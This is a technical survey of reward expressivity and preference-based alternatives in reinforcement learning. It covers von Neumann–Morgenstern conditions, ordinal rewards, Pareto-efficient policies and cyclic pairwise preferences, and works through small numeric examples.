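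Checking whether any reward function produces a given policy order takes polynomial time if rewards can be any real numbers, but is NP-hard if they can take only finitely many values. Abel and colleagues prove the hardness result for policy orders when entering each state gives a reward of 0 or 1, where the difficulty is choosing which states give 1. Their proof reduces a known hard problem about satisfying logical clauses to this one.

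A designer may also want one reward function for several environments. The same method can search for it, but a task may be expressible in each environment and not in all of them at once. Suppose rewards in the two-state example are the same at both steps, and the designer wants aa and bb to tie below ab. This requires x = 0.75 if b leads back to state 1 with probability 0.5, and x = 0.85 if the probability is 0.7, so no single x works in both environments.

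To estimate how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues ran their algorithm on 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each data point. By default, the processes had four states and three actions, which allows 81 deterministic policies that use the same rule at every step. Some sets were inexpressible in nearly every setting. More sets were expressible when the acceptable policies only had to beat the others than when they also had to tie with one another.

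Abel and colleagues also varied how dissimilar the acceptable policies were, by randomly changing a reference policy's actions more or less often. Fewer sets were expressible when the policies differed more. This fits the single-change test, since very different policies are harder to connect without passing through an unacceptable one. They warn that such trends may depend on the environments they chose.

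They then tested a designed reward on the grid with a goal and a fire, where 35 percent of moves slip sideways. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious near the fire. Q-learning quickly found one of them with the designed reward. With the usual rewards of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned a policy that nearly matched an acceptable one. That is unsurprising, because the designed reward was computed from the acceptable policies and the usual rewards favor slightly different behavior.

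### Conditions for a numeric value on histories

A more general approach begins with preferences over what happens, instead of a list of policies. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s exactly when a person's preferences between lotteries amount to maximizing an expected number. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. If the outcomes are complete histories, every policy produces a lottery. The theorem has four conditions:

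| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two lotteries, one is better or they tie |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is better |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C ties with B |

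Preferences meet all four conditions if and only if we can assign each history h a utility u(h) so that one lottery is better than another exactly when its expected utility is higher. We can construct these utilities by assigning 1 to the best history and 0 to the worst. The utility of any other history is the number p for which that history is exactly as good as a lottery that yields the best history with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p.

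*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) derives rewards from such utilities. The reward for a step is the utility of the history including that step minus the utility of the history before it. These differences add up to the utility of the whole run, so the four conditions guarantee a reward function, provided it can depend on the entire history.

The different-actions task satisfies all four. Its utility is 1 for the histories cd and dc and 0 for cc and dd, so the reward in room 2 depends on what the agent did in room 1.

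### Preferences that break the four conditions

Dominance violates completeness because it leaves aa and bb incomparable at x = 0.8. Bowling and colleagues mention that some philosophers consider justice and mercy to be incomparable values.

Majority voting can break transitivity. Suppose one designer ranks three policies, from best to worst, as ab, aa, bb; another ranks them aa, bb, ab; and a third ranks them bb, ab, aa. Two of the three designers prefer ab to aa, two prefer aa to bb, and two prefer bb to ab, a cycle that no assignment of returns can reproduce.

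A limit on risk can break independence. Let x = 0.4, so that bb returns 1.5 from state 1 and ab returns 1.4. The designer wants the highest return but allows at most a 25 percent chance of being in state 2 at step 2. Policy bb has a 50 percent chance, so the designer prefers ab. Mixing each policy equally with ab reverses this preference, because ab is unchanged, while the mixture of bb and ab has exactly a 25 percent chance of state 2 and returns 1.45.

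The same goal also violates continuity. The mixture that returns 1.45 is better than ab, and ab is better than bb. But adding any more bb to that mixture exceeds the limit and makes it worse than ab, so no combination of the mixture and bb ties with ab. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constrained goals can violate both conditions.

An absolute priority for safety violates only continuity. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, consider an outcome so bad that no gain justifies any chance of it. Suppose reaching state 2 is such an outcome, with x = 0.8. The safe policy aa must then rank above every policy that might take b at step 1. A penalty of 1,000 for state 2 does not ensure this, because a policy that takes b with probability 0.0003 at step 1, and always at step 2, still returns about 1.65, more than aa's 1.6. The same happens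 with any finite penalty if the probability of taking b at step 1 is small enough.

This failure involves only randomized policies. The original rewards at x = 0.8 already put the four deterministic policies in the safety-first order: ab, aa, bb, ba. To cover the randomized ones too, the designer can use a list of rewards and compare the first entries, using the second only to break ties. Shakerinava and colleagues credit Melvin Hausner with proving in 1954 that preferences that meet every condition except continuity always have this form. In one of their examples, which has four steps, an agent gives up a high reward for a safer route but takes the higher reward when both routes are equally safe.

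### The extra condition for rewards on single transitions

Rewards that depend only on the latest transition require a fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Let t be a transition and let A and B be two possible futures. Without discounting, the condition is that these two coin tosses tie:

½ (t, then A) + ½ B

½ (t, then B) + ½ A

In both tosses, the agent has a 50 percent chance of each future and of t, so additive rewards give the tosses the same expected return. With a discount factor γ(t), the weights become 1/(1 + γ(t)) for the history that includes t and γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) for the other history.

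Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if rewards on single transitions express them. To get the rewards, let B be the empty history, with utility 0, and let r(t) be the utility of t alone. The condition then becomes

u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t) u(A)

which is a Bellman equation for histories. It also shows how to find the discount factor. If a transition is worth 2 and doing it twice in a row is worth 3, its discount factor is 0.5.

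The tosses above can involve histories of different lengths, which an agent with a fixed horizon never has to compare. For the undiscounted case, Bowling and colleagues also derive a version of the rule that avoids such comparisons. Under this version, swapping the first transitions of two equally likely histories must leave the lottery equally good. The different-actions task violates this rule because a coin toss between cd and dc always succeeds, but swapping the first buttons gives a toss between dd and cc, which always fails.

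In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) study a weaker condition called memorylessness, which requires that the ranking of possible futures not depend on the past. The different-actions task violates this condition too, since d is better after c and c is better after d. Under memorylessness, each transition has a reward and a positive multiplier that applies to everything that follows. Every multiplier must be 1 for the result to be an ordinary sum of rewards.

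A preference can be memoryless even if no sum of rewards produces it. Suppose an agent can accept or decline an advance of 0.5 in return for half of its later income. Either way, it can then earn 2 by working or nothing by resting.

| First choice | Works later | Rests later |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 2 | 0 |
| Takes the advance | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Working is better than resting after either choice, so the preference is memoryless. But working alone is the better first choice only if the agent will work later. If each policy's value were the sum of its rewards, the gap between the first choices would be the same in both columns.

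A fixed discount factor has similar limits. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, imagines an agent that walks along a cliff forever and can jump down to a lower path but not climb back. The high path is worth 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards chosen to match the values of the best plans give staying on the high path a value of −30 and staying on the middle path a value of −20. The best plans keep their correct values, but staying on the middle path now ranks above staying on the high path. Pitis therefore lets the discount factor depend on the state and action.

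### The reward hypothesis and the choice of state

Richard Sutton's 2004 reward hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a numeric reward. Bowling and colleagues prove a theorem that specifies which goals fit the hypothesis, but they neither accept nor reject it outright. The remaining disagreement is about which of the other goals are counterexamples.

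Some of the failures may be due only to a poor choice of state. Recording the first choice in the state makes both the two-room task and the advance-payment example expressible. Pitis generalizes this by treating two histories as the same internal state if they end in the same environment state and lead to the same ranking of everything the agent could do next. For the two rooms, this produces exactly the two versions of room 2. In general, however, it may produce infinitely many internal states.

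*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) applies the same idea to animals with several drives. A single reward can combine hunger and thirst even when their relative importance depends on the situation, as long as the state includes the situation.

Sometimes the only memory a reward needs is the step number. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) considers objectives that discount at different rates. Suppose one person does not discount and another halves the value of a benefit with every step. One action gives the patient person a benefit of 2, and the other gives the impatient person a benefit of 3. If a designer adds up their discounted benefits, the second action is better at step 1, by 3 to 2, but the first is better at step 2, by 2 to 1.5. A reward that does not depend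 on the step cannot produce this reversal, but the finite-horizon rewards r_t(s, a) can.

Abel and colleagues keep the state fixed because, in their setting, the designer receives an environment whose states and actions are already defined. Rewards that depend on the whole history are also hard to learn, because the number of histories grows exponentially with their length. The two rooms need only one extra bit, so how strong this objection is depends on how much of the past the goal involves.

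Bowling and colleagues object to defining a goal as a set of policies because such a goal already specifies the behavior, so the agent only has to work out how to carry it out. They start instead from preferences over histories, which a designer can hold before knowing the environment. On this view, it makes no sense to prefer one policy over another if both always produce the same histories.

More memory does not help with preferences that violate the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. Under the 25 percent limit at x = 0.4, the best policy is an equal mixture of ab and bb. Even if utilities can depend on the whole history, the mixture's expected utility is the average of those of ab and bb, so it cannot exceed both. A designer could try subtracting a penalty from the reward for each visit to state 2. With a penalty of 0.2, ab, bb and every mixture of them tie, so the desired mixture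 still does not rank above the others. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* also treats constrained goals as a limit of numeric rewards, for the same reason.

A reward function can make the best policy under a variance penalty optimal without reproducing the penalty's whole order of policies. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the penalty per unit of variance is above 2, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, for a total of exactly 1. This choice depends on the first reward, which the state does not record. Bowling and colleagues trace the problem to their fifth condition and fix it by adding the first reward to the state. The right policy is then best, but the whole order is still not reproduced, because a variance penalty also violates independence. With a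 penalty of 3, a sure return of 3 is better than a sure return of 0, but a coin toss between them scores 1.5 − 3 × 2.25 = −5.25, which is worse than a sure 0.

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether such goals are reasonable or whether the conditions are too strict. Their examples include a designer who wants a certain run to have at least a 50 percent chance and does not care how far above 50 percent it goes. Few designers would regard 50 percent as fine and 49.9 percent as worthless, so a threshold like this often approximates a smoother preference, although legal limits can be exactly this sharp.

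### More expressive ways to state a goal

One alternative is to use several rewards and set a minimum total for each. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that two rewards are enough for the different-actions task. In the two-room version, let d earn 1 on the first reward and −1 on the second, and let c earn 0 on both. To total at least 1 on the first and at least −1 on the second, the agent must press d exactly once.

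Miura's general conditions use visit counts, which determine expected returns. Several rewards, each with a minimum expected return, can separate acceptable from unacceptable policies if and only if no unacceptable policy's counts equal an average of the acceptable policies' counts. A single reward with one minimum can separate them only if no average of the acceptable policies' counts equals an average of the unacceptable policies' counts. The two-room task violates the second condition because cd and dc have the same average counts as cc and dd.

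For deterministic policies, several rewards are always enough to separate the acceptable from the unacceptable, unless an acceptable and an unacceptable policy have identical counts. An unacceptable randomized policy can still meet every minimum. For example, an agent that picks one button at random and presses it in both rooms presses d once on average, so it meets both minimums even though it never does what the designer wants.

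Miura suggests that inexpressible sets violate independence, whereas Bowling and colleagues attribute the same example to a violation of their fifth condition. The two explanations define outcomes differently. If only visit counts matter, an equal mixture of cd and dc is the same as an equal mixture of cc and dd, so preferring cd and dc to cc and dd contradicts independence. If the outcomes are whole histories, the mixtures differ and there is no contradiction.

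Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways to specify objectives, each with every other. One method is at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every policy order that the other can. The comparison covers randomized policies that use the same rule at every step. Several methods are more expressive than ordinary rewards, but many of the alternatives also cannot produce some policy orders.

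A reward machine, for example, has a small memory that determines which reward function applies, so one bit is enough for the two-room task. Temporal logic can also handle that task, with a formula that is true of a run if the buttons differ. But a formula is either true or false of a run, so it cannot strictly order three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment.

The most expressive methods can be impractical. One of them ranks policies by any function of several expected returns, and to be fully expressive it may need a separate reward function for every combination of state, action and next state. With 10 states and 3 actions, that is 300 reward functions. Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the most expressive methods is tractable in general, although they did not study computation directly.

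Abel and Ho compare a reward function to the wording of a sentence, and the order of policies to its meaning. Potential shaping is then like changing a sentence from active to passive, which changes the wording but not the meaning. They also distinguish what a language for goals can express from how easy it is to use, and name dynamic programming as a major advantage of ordinary rewards.

They leave open whether a theory of goals should start from rewards or from preferences. Preferences can cover goals that no reward function expresses, and some of these goals still have optimal policies. But preferences can be much harder to write down, because a complete ranking needs an entry for every policy, while a reward function needs only one number for each action in each state at each step.

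## Ordering policies without numeric rewards

A designer may know that one result is better than another without knowing by how much. For example, a robot's operator can rank patches of ground as safe, mildly dangerous, dangerous or very dangerous, but have no basis for saying that a dangerous step is three times as bad as a mildly dangerous one rather than five times. Rewards known only by rank are called ordinal. In the two-state example, ordinal rewards rank b highest, then a, then state 2, and leave x unspecified.

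### Counting rewards by rank

Ranks cannot be added, so Weng counts how often a policy collects each level. Sorted by level, the earlier visit counts from state 1 are:

| Policy | Top | Middle | Bottom | Top or middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| ab | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| ba | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| bb | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

One policy is at least as good as another if, for every level, it collects at least as many rewards at or above that level. Every policy here collects two rewards in total, so only the "top" and "top or middle" columns matter. By these columns, ab ranks above both aa and ba, and bb ranks above ba. The other three pairs are incomparable. For instance, bb collects more top rewards than ab but fewer rewards from the top two levels combined.

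This rule never contradicts the true rewards, whatever they are, because the return equals

(1 − x) × (top) + x × (top or middle)

Both weights are positive, so a policy that is at least as high as another in both columns has at least as high a return for every x. If each policy is higher in one column, one has the higher return when x is near 0 and the other when x is near 1. The three incomparable pairs are therefore the ones that switch order as x rises.

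From state 2, ab and bb tie and beat the other two policies, so starting there does not change any of this. Both are therefore undominated, and no policy is best. Policy switching cannot help, because each policy's value is now a pair of counts, and neither pair is higher than the other.

A stricter rule compares the counts of top rewards first and uses lower levels only to break ties. It gives the total order bb, ab, ba, aa, the same as for a small x. The drawback is that a single top reward outweighs a hundred middle ones.

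None of these rules depends on when rewards arrive. Expected counts also don't depend on how rewards are spread over runs. A policy that earns two top rewards in half of all runs and none in the rest has the same expected count of top rewards as a policy that earns one in every run.

### When counting amounts to adding numbers

Weng's representation theorem identifies the preferences over counts that are equivalent to adding up numeric rewards. They have to meet three conditions:

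| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Total preorder | Any two lists of counts are comparable, and the comparisons are transitive |
| Common additions | Adding the same rewards to both lists does not change which is better |
| No infinite advantages | Any advantage, repeated often enough, makes up for any disadvantage |

Preferences meet all three conditions if and only if each level k can be assigned a number u_k such that the better of two lists is the one with the higher sum of count times u_k. The proof comes from measurement theory, which studies when objects can be given numeric weights. A list of rewards is like a bag of objects on a balance. If the balance can compare any two bags, and adding the same object to both doesn't change the result, then a bag's weight is the sum of the weights of its contents.

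Comparing cumulative counts fails the first condition. Comparing top counts first fails the third, because no number of middle rewards can make up for losing one top reward.

Weng states the second condition for adding one whole reward at a time. That is enough for single runs, but expected counts can be fractions, so the condition must also cover fractional additions. Otherwise, ranking policies by their expected number of top rewards, rounded down, would meet all three conditions. Policies ab, ba and bb would then tie at 1, but no x between 0 and 1 produces that tie.

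### Reference points

The theorem guarantees that suitable numbers exist but does not supply them. Weng proposes that the designer choose a reference distribution over the levels instead. The value of a level is then the probability that it is at least as good as a random draw from the reference. If the reference puts probabilities m_top, m_mid and m_bot on the three levels, their values are 1, m_mid + m_bot and m_bot. Rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 gives

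x = m_mid / (m_top + m_mid)

With a uniform reference, x = 1/2 and policies ab and bb tie. A random reward from either policy is at least as good as a uniform draw 5/6 of the time, compared with 3/4 for ba and 2/3 for aa. In a 2012 paper, Weng observes that evenly spaced rewards always correspond to a uniform reference. A designer who numbers the levels 0, 1, 2 and 3 has therefore chosen a uniform reference, perhaps without realizing it.

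The reference can also be a single level, an example run or an existing policy. Weng suggests using the recorded games of a good human player for a character in a strategy game. If the reference is a run or a policy, the start state must be known, because the counts depend on it.

Using one of the four policies as the reference gives these results from state 1:

| Reference policy | x | Best policy |
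|---|---|---|
| aa | 1 | aa and ab tie |
| ab | 1/2 | ab and bb tie |
| ba | 1/3 | bb |
| bb | 0 | bb |

None of them makes ab the only best policy, but a randomized reference can. If the reference takes a at step 1 and tosses a coin at step 2, x is 3/4.

A reference point can make a robot too willing to take very dangerous steps. Weng suggests guiding a robot through hostile terrain by a path that its operator finds acceptable. Suppose this path has six safe steps, three mildly dangerous ones and one dangerous one. Safe, mildly dangerous, dangerous and very dangerous steps then have values of 1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0. The robot prefers one safe step and one very dangerous step, which total 1, to two mildly dangerous steps, which total 0.8. The gap in value between two neighboring levels equals the share of steps in the reference path that are at the better level. A good path contains few dangerous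 steps, so the robot has little reason to prefer a dangerous step to a very dangerous one.

How ties are counted also matters. The 2011 paper counts a tie with the reference as a win if the bottom level is neutral and all others are good, but as a loss if the top level is neutral and all others are bad. With bb as the reference, the first convention gives x = 0 and the second gives x = 1. Weng acknowledges that the method replaces the difficulty of choosing numbers with the difficulty of choosing a reference.

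### Quantiles

The 2012 paper adds a criterion that needs no reference, the τ quantile. This is the reward level a fraction τ of the way through a policy's expected rewards, ordered from worst to best. The median is the τ = 0.5 quantile. From state 1, half of ab's rewards are at the middle level and half at the top, while a quarter of bb's are at the bottom and the rest at the top.

| Policy | 0.2 quantile | 0.4 quantile | 0.6 quantile |
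|---|---|---|---|
| aa | Middle | Middle | Middle |
| ab | Middle | Middle | Top |
| ba | Bottom | Middle | Top |
| bb | Bottom | Top | Top |

The 0.2 quantile ranks ab above bb, and the 0.4 quantile reverses that order. A low τ gives a more cautious ordering because it compares policies by their worse rewards. At τ = 0.5, the quantile for ab falls on the boundary between middle and top, so the designer has to say which level counts. These are quantiles of single rewards. Quantiles of the total return, which are common in finance, would again require numeric rewards.

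Quantiles order policies coarsely, since three levels give at most three groups. At τ = 0.6, ba ties with ab, although ab has better counts. To break ties, Weng suggests maximizing the share of rewards above the quantile. This puts ab ahead of aa at τ = 0.2 but leaves the tie at τ = 0.6, where the tied policies' quantile is already the top level.

Finding the best achievable quantile takes at most one linear program per level, apart from boundary cases. Each program finds the smallest possible share of rewards at or below its level. The search starts at the bottom level and moves up, stopping at the first level where this share reaches τ. For τ = 0.4, the smallest share is 0 at the bottom level and 1/4 at the middle level or below, which bb attains. Both are less than 0.4, so the best quantile is the top level.

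Randomizing does not raise the best quantile, because the quantile of a mixture always lies between those of its parts. Weng uses this to prove that, in discounted processes without a fixed end, some deterministic policy is best from any given start state. The same argument works for a finite horizon.

However, when policies are ranked by their median reward, the best policy can change with the start state, and backward induction can fail. Suppose plan P gives the top level 52 percent of the time and the bottom level 48 percent, while plan Q gives the middle level 62 percent of the time and the bottom level 38 percent. P has the higher median. Now suppose the agent faces this choice only half the time, and otherwise gets the bottom level with 60 percent probability and the middle level with 40 percent. If it plans to follow P, it gets the bottom level 54 percent of the time overall, so the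 median is the bottom level. If it plans to follow Q, it gets the bottom level 49 percent of the time, so the median is the middle level. The agent should therefore plan on Q in advance, but it will prefer P once it reaches the choice.

### Asking the designer

A few questions are sometimes enough to find the best policy. For policies starting from state 1, one can ask whether two middle rewards are better than one top and one bottom reward. If they are better, x is above 1/2 and ab is the best policy, and if they are worse, bb is best.

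Two questions settle the whole order, unless an answer is a tie, and the designer can answer them without naming a number. The first is whether three middle rewards are better than two top rewards and one bottom reward, which tests whether x is greater than 2/3. If the answer is no, the second question tests x against 1/2, as above. If it is yes, the second question compares four middle rewards with three top rewards and one bottom reward, which tests x against 3/4.

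A designer can also stop asking questions before it is certain which policy is best. The regret of a policy is how far its return falls short of the best return. If x could be anything from 0 to 1, ab and bb could each have a regret of up to 0.5. A policy that tosses a coin to choose between a and b at step 1, then takes b at step 2, has a regret of at most 0.25. If answers then narrow x to between 0.4 and 0.8, ab has a regret of at most 0.1, which may be small enough for the designer to stop.

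Weng credits Regan and Boutilier (2009) with a method for eliciting rewards that uses the largest possible regret, but criticizes the large amount of computation it requires. Weng also reports that when rewards are only partly known, finding the best stationary deterministic policy by this kind of worst-case criterion is NP-hard.

### Keeping every policy that could be best

If nobody can answer such questions, one can keep all the policies that are best for some x. This turns ordinal rewards into a multi-objective problem whose objectives are the cumulative counts. A policy is efficient if no other policy Pareto-dominates it. Mifrani and Noll show that a policy is efficient if and only if it maximizes a weighted sum of the objectives with positive weights. With weights 1 − x and x, the sum is the return. The efficient policies from state 1 are therefore ab, bb and mixtures of the two.

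The same approach works for any finite-horizon process whose rewards are lists of numbers. It gives a set of efficient policies instead of a single best one, and someone still has to choose from that set. Because the Bellman equations can fail for such rewards, Mifrani and Noll search the corners of the solid of visit counts. They find one efficient policy by maximizing a weighted sum of the rewards, with arbitrary positive weights. They then use linear programs to test its neighbors, which differ from it by one action in one state at one step, and repeat this from each efficient neighbor. The search finds every efficient deterministic policy because a path of efficient neighbors connects any two of them.

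They tried it on the design of a two-component system, where the aims are low cost and high reliability. With five options for each component, an average of 12.5 of the 625 deterministic policies were efficient. With 100 options for each, the average was 30.7 out of 100 million.

Even these small numbers overstate the choice. The model considers the two components in random order, so a policy can lead to different designs depending on which component comes first. In one example with ten efficient policies, six amount to a coin toss between two designs. The other four always produce the same design:

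| Option for component 1 | Option for component 2 | Cost | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.68 | 31% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.71 | 54% |
| 4 | 2 | 1.02 | 64% |
| 4 | 5 | 1.58 | 73% |

Few designers would accept the first, since the second costs only 0.03 more and is far more reliable.

The set of efficient policies can also grow exponentially with the horizon H. Suppose that at each step t an agent gives 2^t points to one of two objectives. Every policy yields the same total, so none is better than another on both objectives. All 2^H policies are therefore efficient, which is more than a million when H = 20.

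An efficient policy must also not be dominated by any randomized policy. If three policies score (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0.9, 0.9), the third is not efficient, because choosing between the first two by a fair coin toss gives an average score of (1, 1), which exceeds 0.9 in both components. Someone who will use a policy only once might still prefer the third.

### Preferences over whole runs

The methods so far attach a level or a list of numbers to each step. Another line of work, which Colaço Carr and colleagues trace to Mitten (1974) and Sobel (1975), starts from preferences over what happens as a whole. Mitten looked for conditions on preferences that guarantee that an optimal policy exists, and assumed a separate ranking of partial policies for each state.

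Colaço Carr and colleagues need only one ranking, because people usually give feedback on whole runs or parts of runs. Their model, the Direct Preference Process, has the finite horizon and history-dependent transitions described earlier, but it replaces rewards with a preference relation over probability distributions of complete runs. Let D^π(h) be the distribution that results from following policy π after history h. For π to be optimal, D^π(h) must be at least as good as any other policy's distribution after every attainable history h.

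A total preorder lets the designer compare any two distributions over runs, but it does not guarantee that some policy is best at every point in a run. In a version of a known counterexample, an agent can press a button or wait at each of two steps, and after the first step a light turns green or red with equal probability. The designer prefers more presses if the run is certain to begin with waiting and a green light, and fewer presses otherwise. At the start, the light's color is uncertain, so the best plan is never to press. But if the agent waits and the light turns green, pressing is better, so no policy is best at both points.

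The missing condition is consistency. If B is at least as good as A, then a mixture of B and C must be at least as good as a mixture of A and C in the same proportions. This is weaker than von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition because it lets mixing turn a strict preference into a tie. It still rules out reversals, which occur with the light and the median.

If preferences form a total preorder and are consistent, some deterministic policy is optimal. Colaço Carr and colleagues also prove a counterpart of the Bellman equations. Let D^π(h, a) be the distribution that results from taking action a after h and then following π. A policy π is optimal if

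D^π(h) ≿ D^π(h, a)

for every action a and every attainable history h before the end.

The proof works backward, like the one for numeric rewards, but uses mixtures of distributions instead of averages of values. Suppose π is at least as good as any other policy π' after every history one step longer than h. After h, π' achieves a mixture of the distributions it achieves after those longer histories. By consistency, replacing each of these with the distribution π achieves after the same history cannot make the mixture worse. The new mixture is made up of the distributions D^π(h, a), so it is no better than the best of them. By the inequality, D^π(h) is at least as good as that best one, so π is at least as good as π' after h.

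This generality may require the recursion to make a separate choice for every history. A process with 10 states, 3 actions and 5 steps has 50 combinations of state and step, but up to 8.1 million histories at the last step alone.

Consistency also allows a randomized policy to be optimal even if it sometimes takes an inferior action. Suppose someone judges a distribution only by the best run it could produce. Their preferences are total and consistent, but they consider a coin toss between a good action and a bad one as good as the good action. Colaço Carr and colleagues overlook this case in their test for agents with limited information. The test is exact for deterministic policies, and for all policies if independence holds.

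### Tie-breaking and unacceptable risk

Two of their examples have optimal policies although no reward function expresses the preferences. One uses a second criterion to break ties in the first. In the two-state example with x = 1/2, let the first criterion be the expected return and the second be the expected number of visits to state 2, with fewer being better. Backward induction works on pairs of numbers, which it compares by the first entry and then, if that ties, by the second:

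| Step | State | Value of a | Value of b | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | (0.5, 0) | (1, 0) | b |
| 2 | 2 | no choice | no choice | – |
| 1 | 1 | (1.5, 0) | (1.5, −0.5) | a |

The value of state 2 at step 2 is (0, −1), because being there counts as a visit. In state 1 at step 1 both actions return 1.5, but a leads to fewer visits, so ab is the best policy. The calculation takes about twice as much work as with a single reward.

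A small penalty for visiting state 2 would also make ab best, but no penalty would reproduce the whole order. Similarly, no finite penalty could give safety absolute priority.

In the other example, the designer finds any risk of disaster unacceptable. If a policy has no chance of causing a disaster, its score is its expected utility. If the probability p of disaster is positive, its score is βe^p, where β is a negative constant below the utility of every run. Every policy that risks disaster therefore ranks below every policy that doesn't, and risky policies rank lower as p increases.

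Suppose the disaster is a visit to state 2, and x = 0.8. From state 1, ab ranks first and aa second, and ba and bb tie for last because each has a 50 percent chance of disaster. The tie shows how independence fails, since bb has the higher return but return is ignored when there is any risk. If the agent starts in state 2, the disaster has already happened, so all policies tie from there. The preferences are consistent and an optimal policy exists, but after a disaster they give the agent no reason to act well. Comparing disaster probabilities first and returns second would avoid this problem.

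### Preferences that depend on the past

People's preferences can change with experience. Someone used to a high income may get less pleasure from a modest one, and losses can make an investor more cautious. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, studies such preferences over a finite horizon. The agent chooses how much to consume at each step, and the value of a plan has the form

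V(h) = W(h, c, M(h, V_next))

where h is the history, c is current consumption and V_next lists the plan's value after each possible next state. The function M summarizes this list in one number, and W combines that number with current consumption. If M is the mean and W adds a reward to it, this is the usual recursion for a policy's value. In Haskell's model, both functions can depend on the past.

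Haskell then asks how much of the past the agent has to remember. Two histories can share a memory state if they end in the same physical state, every future plan is equally good after both, and these conditions still hold after both histories are extended in any identical way. Any other memory that supports such a recursion has to distinguish at least as many histories.

A best policy still exists here, but it depends on both the physical state and the memory. Under some technical conditions, solving Bellman equations over these state-memory pairs gives a policy that no history-dependent policy can beat.

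The number of enlarged states depends on how much the memory has to hold. Suppose the pleasure from each step is current consumption minus half of the previous step's consumption. The memory then only has to hold the last amount consumed. With 10 physical states and 5 levels of consumption, there are 50 enlarged states per step, compared with about 10^32 histories by step 20. If preferences depend on every detail of the past, the memory has to hold the whole history, so there are as many enlarged states as histories.

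Limits on what the agent can do may require more memory. Suppose the same agent has 2 units to consume over two steps and consumed nothing before. Consuming both at the first step gives 2 − 1 = 1, consuming one at each step gives 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and consuming both at the second gives 0 + 2 = 2. To plan, the agent must also track its remaining budget, which its preferences alone do not require. In Haskell's model, the physical state changes by chance, regardless of consumption, so the results do not directly cover an action like b, which can move the system to state 2.

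### Preferences that go in circles

Policies can also be compared in pairs, without a reference point. Under this rule, one policy is preferred to another if it is more likely to have the better reward when one reward is drawn at random from each. From state 1, bb beats ab, winning 37.5 percent of draws and losing 25 percent. It also beats aa and ba, so bb is best, and this result doesn't require a value for x.

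Weng rejected this rule because it can produce cycles. In an example with five levels, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), three policies collect these shares of rewards:

| Policy | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 51% | 0 | 0 | 49% |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| R | 49% | 0 | 0 | 51% | 0 |

P beats Q in 51 percent of draws, Q beats R in 51 percent, and R beats P in 74 percent, so whichever policy the agent follows, one of the others beats it in more than half of draws.

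*Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) allows such cycles and changes the definition of an optimal policy. A margin M(z, z') measures how strongly someone prefers one state-action pair, z, to another, z'. It is positive if z is better and negative if z' is better. One policy's score against another is the average margin between the state-action pairs that the two policies produce. A policy is optimal if its score is at least zero against every other policy.

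When preferences between policies form a cycle, an optimal policy generally has to randomize, as in rock-paper-scissors. For P, Q and R, the solution is to follow Q about 92 percent of the time and each of the others about 4 percent. Q gets most of the weight because it loses to P by only 2 percentage points, whereas P loses to R by 48. This solution specifies how the agent should act but doesn't rank the remaining policies.

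Their theorems concern long-run averages in processes without a fixed end, where every stationary deterministic policy settles into a single group of recurring states. In these processes, some stationary randomized policy is optimal, even among policies with memory. A linear program finds such a policy in time polynomial in the numbers of states and actions. With 10 states and 3 actions, the program has 41 variables and 71 constraints, while the standard method for such games would require considering all 59,049 stationary deterministic policies.

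The argument carries over to a finite horizon if the margin still compares single states and actions, because the possible visit counts form a polytope. The linear program also grows with the number of steps. Much of the earlier finite-horizon work compares whole runs or final states instead. According to Colaço Carr and colleagues, that work does not establish whether memoryless policies do as well as those with memory, or how hard it is to find an exact solution.

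For larger problems they propose an iterative method, Hedged Policy Iteration. Each round scores states and actions by their average margin over the current policy's behavior, then shifts probability toward actions with better long-run scores. The policies may cycle without settling, so the method returns one whose visit counts are the average over all rounds. The error bound shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

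Of 11 standard simulated control tasks, the method learned significantly more efficiently than an earlier pairwise method on six and less efficiently on one. These tasks used differences in ordinary rewards, so they had no preference cycles. The method also did better on both tasks with cyclic preferences. In one, a simulated walker's high posture beats speed, speed beats stability, and stability beats high posture, and the optimal policy spends a third of its time on each.
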